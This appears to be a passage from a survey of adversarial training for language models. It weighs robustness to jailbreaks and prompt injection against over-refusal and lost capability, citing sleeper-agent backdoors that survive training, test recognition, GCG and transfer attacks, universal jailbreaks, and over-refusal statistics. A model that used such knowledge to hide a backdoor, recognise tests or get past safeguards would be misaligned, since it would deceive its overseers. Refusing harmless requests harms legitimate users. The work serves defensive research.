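The training attacks may also have features that real attacks lack. A suffix search often produces strings that look random, an embedding attack can produce inputs that don't correspond to any text, and a simulated inbox may contain obviously invented people. A model could learn to behave safely whenever it detects these features. It would then do well in tests that share them but poorly against an attacker whose input looks ordinary.

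Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that adversarial training can have this kind of effect. They trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then searched for other prompts that caused the same misbehaviour and trained the models to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Training had made them better at telling the trigger from imitations, which hid the problem from anyone who didn't know the trigger.

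Hubinger's team planted the misbehaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. But it shows that, even after adversarial training, a model can behave well on all the attacks a developer can find and still misbehave on other inputs.

Damianakis and Psounis describe a milder case of narrow learning that Anthropic encountered with Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. Those versions seem to have learned to distrust a particular part of the prompt. This differs from recognising a test, but in both cases the model's caution depends on a feature that an attacker can avoid.

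Realistic training scenarios reduce this risk. Wallace and colleagues took most of GPT-Red's scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used for ordinary training, so the task gives the defender little sign that an attack is present. In several of their published examples, GPT-5.6 identifies the planted text as an injection in its written reasoning before ignoring it. This recognition is useful if it depends on the text's source and purpose, but less so if it depends on GPT-Red's style.

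GPT-5.6's resistance to the human-written attacks counts against the second explanation, because GPT-Red didn't write them, but it doesn't rule out that the model recognises competition scenarios as tests. To check, OpenAI would need to compare how the model behaves in those scenarios with how it behaves under attacks of similar strength in real use.

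## What each choice costs on harmless requests

A model that reacts to the surface features of attacks may also refuse harmless requests that share those features. Adversarial training can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. Image researchers were the first to see this. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network trained without attacks.

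### Why robustness can reduce accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some of this loss can be unavoidable. They proved it for a simple model in which every input has a label y, either 1 or −1, and two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with a probability such as 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d faint features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

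Suppose there are 10,000 faint features and η is 0.03. One faint feature points to the right label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points to the right label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the faint features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift the average of the faint features from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that relies on that average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of 2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so robustness lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs by about five points.

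Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their model. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the limit applies to every classifier. But adversarial training doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on unaltered pictures of handwritten digits when there were few pictures to train on.

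In the same year, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues made the trade-off adjustable with TRADES, which they introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted change can push across a decision boundary. The developer minimises

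E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

where f(x) is the model's output on the unaltered picture, x′ is a permitted alteration of it, and D measures how far apart the two outputs are. A larger β gives more weight to stable outputs. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61%, and reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.64% to 84.92%.

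### When the conflict is avoidable

In Tsipras and colleagues' model, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict if the strong feature is always right, or if the attacker is too weak to reverse the faint features. More generally, a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the attacker's permitted changes never alter an input's correct answer.

Standard picture sets seem to meet this condition. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between CIFAR-10 pictures from different categories. Even the closest pair differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack limit is 0.031, so attacks on both pictures could close a gap of only 0.062. They concluded that the accuracy lost in practice comes from the training methods and from how well the resulting networks generalise.

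The same reasoning suggests that language models can often avoid the conflict. "How do I kill a Linux process?" shares a word with requests for help with murder, but its aim is different. A model that refuses every request containing "kill" relies on something like the strong feature, a cue that resists some kinds of tampering but isn't always right. A model that responds to the aim of a request can refuse to help with murder and still answer the Linux question.

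Embedding attacks without a size limit are an exception. They can make a harmful request identical to a harmless one, so training against them may push a model towards refusing harmless requests as well.

### Lost capability and over-refusal

A model can refuse too much or lose knowledge, and either problem can occur without the other. Researchers use different tests for each.

MMLU measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and ARC uses school science questions. Researchers often score such tests by checking which listed answer has the highest probability under the model, so the model has no chance to refuse. AlpacaEval measures the quality of written answers by having a judge model compare them with a reference model's answers.

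XSTest measures over-refusal. Its harmless part has 250 requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing a computer process, and the score is the share the model answers. WildJailbreak has a harder set of harmless prompts, written in the style of jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues used an easier test of 40 simple harmless queries.

XSTest doesn't measure how often a model refuses ordinary users. If one request in 200 resembles those in XSTest, a model that refuses half of XSTest would refuse about half of those requests, or 0.25% of all requests. These refusals could still fall heavily on groups such as nurses or security engineers, whose ordinary work sounds dangerous.

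### Costs in image classification

Curriculum adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.70% to 90.36% in Cai and colleagues' experiments. When Wang and colleagues retested the method on another network, accuracy was 77.43%, perhaps because they did not round pixel values. Wang and colleagues' own method, dynamic adversarial training, reached 85.03%, slightly less than Mądry and colleagues' 87.3%.

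Friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack soon after it succeeds, had 89.34% accuracy on unaltered pictures when attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, and 87.00% when the limit was 16. Together with the TRADES results, this is good evidence that training against stronger attacks lowers accuracy on pictures. Increasing the strength gradually doesn't reliably prevent the loss.

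### Costs in language models

The table shows how each method changed a model's results on harmless requests. Each row compares a model's results before and after training, with both results taken from the same group's tests.

| Training | Model | Tested by | XSTest requests answered | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | Hu and colleagues | 66.0% → 46.4% | MMLU 63.8% → 63.7% |
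| Latent adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | Hu and colleagues | 66.0% → 44.4% | MMLU 63.8% → 61.9% |
| MixAT with some GCG | Llama 3 8B | Hu and colleagues | 66.0% → 45.6% | MMLU 63.8% → 61.2% |
| Distributional adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | Hu and colleagues | 66.0% → 46.4% | MMLU 63.8% → 63.9% |
| Distributional adversarial training | Qwen2.5 14B | Hu and colleagues | 74.8% → 46.4% | MMLU 78.9% → 77.3% |
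| Latent adversarial training | Llama 3.1 8B | Liu and colleagues | 92.4% → 0.4% | – |
| Self-RedTeam | Llama 3.1 8B | Liu and colleagues | 92.4% → 94.9% | AlpacaEval 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | Llama 3.1 8B | Paulus and colleagues | 84.4% → 75.6% | AlpacaEval 29.9% → 13.1% |
| AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B | Paulus and colleagues | 84.4% → 88.0% | AlpacaEval 29.9% → 32.8% |

In Hu and colleagues' tests, the training methods increased over-refusal far more than they reduced knowledge. On Llama 3, each of the four methods the table lists for these tests cut XSTest compliance by about 20 points but changed MMLU scores by less than three. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage. Distributional adversarial training draws its prompts from natural language, but it did no better on XSTest than the methods that search for the worst case.

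Latent adversarial training had the most extreme result. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a Llama 3.1 model answered 231 of the 250 harmless requests before training and only one afterwards. On Qwen2.5 7B, compliance fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. Hu and colleagues found a much milder effect on a Llama 3 model, so attacking a model's activations doesn't always cause near-total refusal.

Comparing results between papers is risky even when the test has the same name. Liu and colleagues report that the original Qwen2.5 14B answered 95.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, while Hu and colleagues report 74.8%. Both figures are for the model without adversarial training, so the 21-point gap, which is as large as most of the effects in the table, must come from differences in the test set-up or scoring. Hu and colleagues also point out that a rival defence, Circuit Breakers, used XSTest in its training,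 so its high score of 67.2% is meaningless as a test result.

In its developers' tests, Self-RedTeam slightly raised XSTest compliance on the three Qwen models and maintained or improved their conversational quality. Conversational quality fell only on the Llama models. Paulus and colleagues found a much larger loss on Llama, where MMLU also fell from 69.3% to 64.8%, but they had trained that model themselves with the public code. For Qwen2.5 7B, they used the version that Liu and colleagues had released, and its XSTest compliance was 82.8%, compared with 82.4% for the original model. The Llama results may therefore differ because of the training run rather than the tests.

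AdvGame shows why one over-refusal test isn't enough. On Llama, XSTest compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, but compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. The model evidently learned to treat the style of a jailbreak as a sign of harm, even though it answered most plain questions containing sensitive words. On Qwen2.5 7B, compliance with the WildJailbreak prompts fell much less, from 100% to 94.4%. Both models largely kept their general ability.

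WARDEN gives more weight to the training examples a model handles worst, and its effect on harmless requests depended on how its temperature was set. When the version that learns its temperature was added to continuous adversarial training, Llama 3 answered 65% of the 40 simple queries, compared with 100% without WARDEN, though its MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points. With the version that recalculates the temperature for each batch, Llama 3 still answered all 40.

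A model that answers all 40 queries could still refuse several percent of harmless requests in general. Training the model again can also change the score considerably. The publicly released Llama 3 model with continuous adversarial training answered 85% of the queries, while Zhang and colleagues' own copy, trained with the public code, answered 100%.

### Finishing the task under prompt injection

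For prompt injection, researchers measure the cost by how often a defended agent completes the user's task when nobody is attacking it.

Training a model to ignore injections can make it worse at harmless requests. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, reports that an undefended model scored 1.0 on a reading-comprehension test without attacks, but only 0.84 after being trained with SecAlign++ to ignore injections. With most of the separate filters and cleaning tools, the score stayed between 0.96 and 1.0, although one filter lowered it to 0.61. The trained model resisted the platform's strongest attack much better than most of those tools did.

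PIPETTE shows no such loss. When no attack was present, its agents completed 63 of 97 tasks (64.95%) after training, compared with 60 (61.86%) before. The improvement is only three tasks, so it could easily be chance.

There is little public evidence of how training against GPT-Red's attacks affected GPT-5.6's handling of harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues describe building tests of both over-refusal and robustness, but they give no over-refusal score. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI said it had tested over-refusal and broader performance and found normal capabilities intact. Outsiders can't tell how large any loss was, because they have no figures for a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without those attacks.

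Rewarding defenders for completing the original task, as OpenAI did, should help limit the drop in performance on harmless requests. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on a wide range of ordinary tasks.

### How much of the cost comes from attacker strength

Experiments that change only the attacker suggest that a stronger one hurts a language model's performance on harmless requests less than the table might imply. In AdvGame, letting the attacker improve during training made the defender safer and barely changed its general ability. The defender scored 61.3% on Arena-Hard, which tests answers to difficult requests, compared with 61.8% when the attacker didn't improve. The comparison doesn't include an over-refusal test, so it doesn't show whether the defender refused more harmless requests.

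Liu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5 14B does include one. They trained one model by self-play and another on fixed prompts, with the same kind of supervised training on ordinary conversation:

| Training | XSTest answered | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 96.9% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 96.3% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

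Self-play made the model refuse about two more harmless jailbreak-style prompts in every hundred than training on fixed prompts did. That is a real drawback if repeated runs confirm it, but it is far smaller than the 20-point falls in Hu and colleagues' tests. An increase in refusals is plausible, since Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that a larger attacker model led the defender to refuse more harmless requests.

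In Hu and colleagues' results, training on natural prompts alone, with no embedding attack, reduced XSTest compliance on Llama 3 from 66.0% to 53.6%. Adding the embedding attack reduced it further, to 46.4%, so the attack accounted for about 7 of the 20 points lost. But the two effects aren't additive, because continuous adversarial training without the natural prompts also ended at 46.4%.

Covering more attacks can make a model more robust with little effect on how it handles harmless requests. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of natural prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the model became much more robust and XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%. Zhang and colleagues found that changing how far WARDEN could shift weight towards difficult examples had a large effect on robustness and little on general performance. They tested this on only one model, and the refusals on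 Llama 3 show that the result doesn't always hold.

### Harmless look-alikes, retained data and penalties

The harmless examples used in training seem to matter more than the strength of the attackers. A model that sees suspicious wording only in harmful requests can lower its loss by refusing every request that contains it. This strategy fails when training also includes harmless prompts with the same wording, because the model is supposed to answer those.

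The WildJailbreak experiments provide the clearest test. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data almost eliminated refusals of such prompts, without requiring weaker attacks in training. Self-RedTeam uses harmless seeds for the same purpose. For example, a seed about deleting government files has a harmless counterpart about reading public ones.

Ordinary conversations seem to preserve a model's knowledge but not its willingness to answer harmless questions that sound alarming. Hu and colleagues used a large set of general chats as retained data, meaning harmless data included to preserve the model's existing behaviour. Their models' MMLU scores barely fell, but the models refused many more XSTest requests. General chats rarely contain harmless questions with alarming words, so they may not teach the model to tell such questions from harmful ones.

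Retained data can have a large effect on conversational quality. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B by self-play, its AlpacaEval score fell from 36.9% to 21.0% without retained data but rose to 38.1% with it. Training on fixed prompts without retained data lowered the score almost as much, to 22.5%, so the learning attacker wasn't the main cause of the fall.

The format of the answers may have been the cause. A self-play version that didn't write out hidden reasoning scored 37.7%, even though it had no retained data. On Llama 3.1, though, leaving out the reasoning led to severe over-refusal. The model answered only 52.8% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method, which used both reasoning and retained data. Developers can't assume that a change that helps one model family will help another.

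The WARDEN results also show that retained data isn't the whole explanation. CAPO uses no retained data, and adding WARDEN to it cut the share of simple queries that Zephyr answered from 97.5% to 55% in one version and 47.5% in the other. But both versions left Mistral at 95% and raised Llama 2 from 85% to 97.5%. The Llama 3 model that answered only 65% was trained with retained data.

A penalty for drifting away from the original model gives the developer a more direct control. Hu and colleagues used

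λ · E[ KL( p₀(· | z) ‖ p(· | z) ) ]

where z is a harmless prompt, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities for each next word, and p gives those of the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A larger λ holds the model closer to its original behaviour on these prompts, much as a smaller β does in TRADES.

Hu and colleagues produced a range of models by varying λ and the number of attack steps. Some answered almost as many XSTest requests as the original Llama 3 and were still about as robust to natural-prompt attacks as models trained with earlier methods. The fall from 66.0% to 46.4% therefore comes from one chosen setting. Comparing two methods at the same level of compliance, as they do in some of their tests, is fairer than comparing a cautious setting of one with a permissive setting of the other.

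### Changing how the model learns from the same attacks

The form of the training signal can also determine how much training worsens the model's responses to harmless requests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of learning from the same pairs of plain and disguised harmful requests. One was the output training described in the previous section, in which the model learns to copy answers the original model wrote in advance.

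Their alternative, on-policy consistency training, uses answers that the model writes during training:

1. Give the disguised request to the model in training, and let it write an answer.
2. Give the plain request to a frozen copy of the original model, and calculate how probable it would have found each word of that answer.
3. Adjust the model in training so that its probabilities move towards those of the frozen copy.

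For each word or word fragment, the difference to reduce is

log p(word | disguised request) − log p₀(word | plain request)

If the model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the difference in their natural log probabilities is 2.08, and training makes that word less likely. If the two agree, the difference is zero and there is nothing to correct. Training also doesn't force the model to imitate text it would no longer write.

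Both methods made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about equally resistant to an adaptive attacker, but on-policy training preserved much more of the model's ability. Output training for jailbreaks reduced the model's scores to single digits on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and following instructions. The harmful requests were the same for both methods, so the difference can't be due to attacker strength.

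Some of the collapse may be over-refusal rather than lost knowledge, because Han and colleagues also found that output training made this model refuse far more often. A model that refuses a mathematics question scores the same as one that can no longer solve it. To separate the two, a developer has to read the failed answers or count the refusals among them.

The pattern also appeared when Han and colleagues trained models not to agree with a user's wrong answers. Output training lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points across the three tests, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of their original values. Across all their tasks and models, on-policy training matched or beat training on fixed answers, allowing for sampling error.

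On-policy training can still cause over-refusal. In a third task, Han and colleagues trained models to mention relevant safety risks, then tested them on harmless questions from the same subjects. Two models did at least as well as before, but Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81, where 1 is best. The capability tests don't cover programming, long documents or conversation, so damage there could go unnoticed. On-policy training also takes more computation, because the model has to write new answers at every step.

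## How much weight the rarest and strongest attackers deserve

Over-refusal and lost ability affect every user, but resistance to experts matters only in the few attempts that experts make. Whether that resistance justifies those losses depends on how much harm an expert could do by succeeding. In the invented example of casual, skilled and expert attackers, Model A failed less often overall than Model B, but an insulting poem and a working weapon each counted as one failure.

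### Weighting failures by harm

Suppose that each success by a casual or skilled attacker does one unit of harm, and each success by an expert does H units. For every 100,000 attempts, the total harm is

Model A: 900 + 495 + 40H = 1,395 + 40H

Model B: 2,700 + 594 + 10H = 3,294 + 10H

B allows 1,899 more failures against casual and skilled attackers and 30 fewer against experts. It is the better choice when an expert's success does more than about 63 times (1,899 / 30) the harm of a casual or skilled attacker's.

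| Harm of an expert's success (H) | Total harm with A | Total harm with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,435 | 3,304 |
| 10 | 1,795 | 3,394 |
| 100 | 5,395 | 4,294 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,001,395 | 10,003,294 |

For nuisance misuse, such as insults or spam, H is probably small. An expert who gets a model to write insults does about as much damage as a casual attacker who does the same, so A is better. For mass-casualty misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, H could be a million or more. In that case B results in a quarter as much harm as A, and the casual and skilled attackers hardly affect either total.

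But H is an average over all of an expert's successes, most of which lead to no disaster. If a disaster does ten million times the harm of a nuisance, but only one expert success in 100,000 leads to one, H is about 100 and B is slightly better. If only one in a million does, H is about 10 and A is better. The experts' share of attempts is just as uncertain. If it were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, H would have to exceed about 630 for B to be better. So two people who agree on every failure rate in the example can still choose different models because they disagree about H or the experts' share of attempts.

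H should also count only the harm that the model's answer makes possible. A trained virologist may learn little from an answer that would help a beginner a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes two main routes to biological harm: the model helping novices make known threats, and the model helping experts. People skilled in biology aren't always skilled at jailbreaks, so it makes sense to base the weight on the subject of the request as well as the attacker's skill. In training, the developer would multiply the loss on each harmful request by the harm that answering it could do, so that a failure on a weapons request counts far more than a failure on a request for an insult.

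### How repeated tries add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If a model fails on 0.1% of tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.63

To bring that chance down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to about one in 100,000.

Independence fails in several ways. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on later tries, while one who loses an account may get no later tries. Repeating an identical prompt adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer. Requests also differ in how vulnerable they are, and this lowers the figure when an attacker keeps trying the same request. Under the beta distribution used in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the expected share of requests still unbroken after N tries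 is

Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N) / ( Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N) )

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α at 0.1 and β at 99.9, the average chance per try is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries break only about 21% of requests.

A developer can estimate α from a modest number of tries and use it to predict what share of requests a more persistent attacker would break. If s is the share broken after n tries, the predicted share after N tries is 1 − (1 − s)(n/N)^α. For example, if 100 tries break 40% of requests and α is 0.3, 1,000 tries should break about 70%. In the paper's tests, using 100 tries to predict the result of 1,000 gave an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

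The 63% figure does hold if every try is a new query drawn at random from the same population, no matter how unevenly the risk is spread. This is closer to the position of a developer, who has to worry about all the queries a model receives. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated the probability, however small, that the model's answer to each query would be harmful, then looked at how the largest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries.

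Researchers found that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the worst query's chance of producing a harmful answer shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose that chance is one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third twice more, the worst of 100,000 queries should have a chance of about 1.7%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would very probably have seen no failure.

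When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but too rough to settle a close choice between two models. They assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same population, and that attackers don't adapt.

Some attackers need many successes rather than one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k tries succeed. If each try works with probability p, this happens with probability p^k, so requiring repeated success favours the defender. Cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI similarly argues that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

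How much weight the rarest and strongest attackers deserve depends on whether a failure sends them back to the start. If each of 100 steps has a 90% chance of success, an attacker who must restart after any failure would need about 37,600 runs on average to complete all 100, while one who can retry the failed step would need only about 111 tries in total. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without changes, removes most of the difficulty because once it works on one step, it will probably work on the rest. OpenAI therefore concentrates its testing on universal jailbreaks.

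### Redwood's attempt at a filter that almost never fails

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used adversarial training to try to make failures so rare that even many tries wouldn't produce one. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured, with injuries standing in for catastrophes.

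The team trained the first classifier on about 166,000 story excerpts that contractors had labelled. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote continuations that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, paraphrased these, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
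3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

The team set the classifier to block any continuation it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the first model could write another, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. A chatbot can't rely on this remedy as much, because a user with a harmless question can't ask a different one instead.

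Adversarial training made failures harder to find. Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44.

The effect on ordinary text was too small to detect. Among 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. At that rate, about 0.08%, there is a 56% chance that the classifier would miss at least one of 1,000 injurious continuations. With only two misses, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, the team would have needed about 300,000 injurious examples with no misses. They would have had to label about 12 million excerpts to find that many, because only 2.4% contained an injury.

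Redwood Research later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that it "fell well short" of its aim and that its original announcement had been too positive. After publication, a team member needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious and let it through.

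Redwood Research blamed several of its own choices. It had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they described borderline injuries rather than obvious ones, and the classifier got little training on the worst failures. It had retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, which let them repeat the same tricks. Redwood also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks.

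The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and sometimes failed because it didn't understand the story, so the project is weak evidence about what a larger model could achieve. The team concluded that developers shouldn't expect this kind of reliability to come easily, but still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches. The project does show that a developer who wants protection from the worst failures has to look for those in particular, because the easiest failures to find may be mild.

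### What an attack costs

Redwood's use of minutes as a measure suggests another way to decide how much weight strong attackers deserve. Few attackers can put unlimited effort into an attack, so a developer could aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth.

How far this works depends partly on how much more compute attackers need as defenders use more. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. They adversarially trained the classifiers on GCG attacks and measured how the compute an attacker needed to reach a fixed success rate changed with longer training.

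The relationship had roughly the form

attack compute ∝ (training compute)^s

with s below 1 for every model size in their main comparison. If s were 0.8, for example, a developer who spent 1,024 times as much on adversarial training would make the attacker spend only 256 times as much. If both sides keep doubling their compute, the attacker gains ground. However, larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the advantage could eventually pass to the defender if models keep growing.

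The attacker's figure is the cost of attacking a single example, while the developer pays for training once. A spammer who needs a million successful attacks pays the attacker's cost a million times, so even a modest increase may deter them, but an attacker who needs one answer about a weapon pays it only once. Raising the cost of attacks therefore protects better against nuisance misuse than against the rare attacker whose single success does great harm. Howe and colleagues also note that training against the cheaper embedding attacks could make the comparison more favourable to defenders.

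Measuring the compute an attack needs can reveal weaknesses that its success rate does not show. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations used by three attacks on open models, including the operations needed to run the target model. Each attack was allowed up to ten steps. Their main measure is the average compute at which an attack first succeeds on half of the harmful requests. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning for safety. A TFLOP is a trillion operations.

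| Attack | Compute to reach 50%, original | Compute to reach 50%, safety-trained | Success after ten steps, original | Success after ten steps, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Never reached | 189.0 TFLOPs | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs | 98% | 75% |
| Fixed templates | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs | 86% | 83% |

Safety training increased the effort needed for both attacks that use readable tricks and reduced it for GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained natural-language attacks but nothing like GCG's strings. A developer who expects only ordinary users might accept that tradeoff, but anyone can run GCG on Qwen3-4B because its parameters are public.

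Tulu 3, another open model, also became easier to attack during its later training. Template attacks needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach 50% success after supervised training, 40.9 after training on preferences between answers, and 25.7 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Those later stages aim at general usefulness as well as safety, and a developer who tests robustness only in the middle of training may release a less robust model than the one tested.

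The safety-trained Qwen model's protection also varied by subject. Template attacks needed about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. Safety training made cybercrime requests easier to exploit when measured by the average risk gained per unit of compute. If cybercrime does more harm than harassment, the less harmful subject got the extra protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues count every success equally and recommend weighting successes by severity in future work.

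None of these attacks took much computing time. A full GCG run on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one GPU, or about one to three minutes per request, so doubling the time an attack takes would deter almost nobody.

OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 was much larger, using over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single A100. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI made further changes.

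Few attackers could match that search, but an attacker might need fewer than the 700,000 hours OpenAI spent, because they could find a different jailbreak early or get one from someone else. The final result of zero applies only to the jailbreak that OpenAI had just worked to stop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes later tests of a newer model, in which searches again found jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then had to address them.

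### How filters and bans change the attackers a model faces

The CyberGym result also shows that much of a product's protection can come from outside the model. Once the attack got past the model's own refusals, the other safeguards accounted for the fall from 83.0% to 10.0%. A developer with such safeguards should train the model for the attackers who get past them, who may be a very different mix from everyone who attacks the product.

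Suppose a filter in the invented example misses 2% of casual attacks, 10% of skilled ones and 50% of expert ones, regardless of whether the model would have resisted them. For every 100,000 attempts, the model receives 1,800 from casual attackers, 990 from skilled ones and 50 from experts. The filter thus raises experts' share of the attacks that reach the model from 0.1% to about 1.8%. With the filter, model B allows about 46 more failures than A against casual and skilled attackers, and 15 fewer against experts. B becomes the better choice once an expert's success does more than about three times the harm of any other attacker's, compared with 63 times without the filter. A filter that mainly stops weak attackers therefore strengthens the case for training the model against strong ones.

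The effect differs by subject. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model to decide what to block. On deliberately difficult tests, this system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 81.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The system doesn't cover harassment, for instance, so safety there depends more on the model's own training, and more of the casual attackers reach the model.

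Two safeguards help most when they fail on different attacks. If a model fails on 10% of cybersecurity attacks and a filter independently misses 18.4%, about 1.8% get through both. If every attack that gets past the model also gets past the filter, 10% still get through. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its filters to make their failures overlap less, but attackers can look for inputs that defeat both.

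Account bans limit the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try leads to a ban with probability d, the chance of success before a ban is

p / ( p + (1 − p) · d )

With p at 0.1% and d at 5%, the chance of success is about 2%, compared with 63% for 1,000 unrestricted tries. But using 50 accounts raises an attacker's chance to 63% again. Bans therefore work best against people who keep trying from one account, and less well against organised groups.

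An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and then use it on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG on a small open Qwen model and sent the resulting text to a larger one, where it succeeded on 15% of requests. The search ran entirely on the small model, so the larger model's owner would have had few failed attempts to notice.

Monitoring lets a developer treat accounts differently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. Vetted security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. Fewer people then face the over-refusal that comes with strong protection, though attackers have more reason to steal a trusted account. OpenAI has also continued to train the model itself against attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared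 with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model.

Bans do much less against prompt injection, because the attacker needs no account with the AI company. Filters can still help, but some attacks still get through. On Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 attacks, an attacker with 15 tries had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An open model is even more exposed, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or bans. Its training then has to withstand every attacker who wants to use it, including experts.
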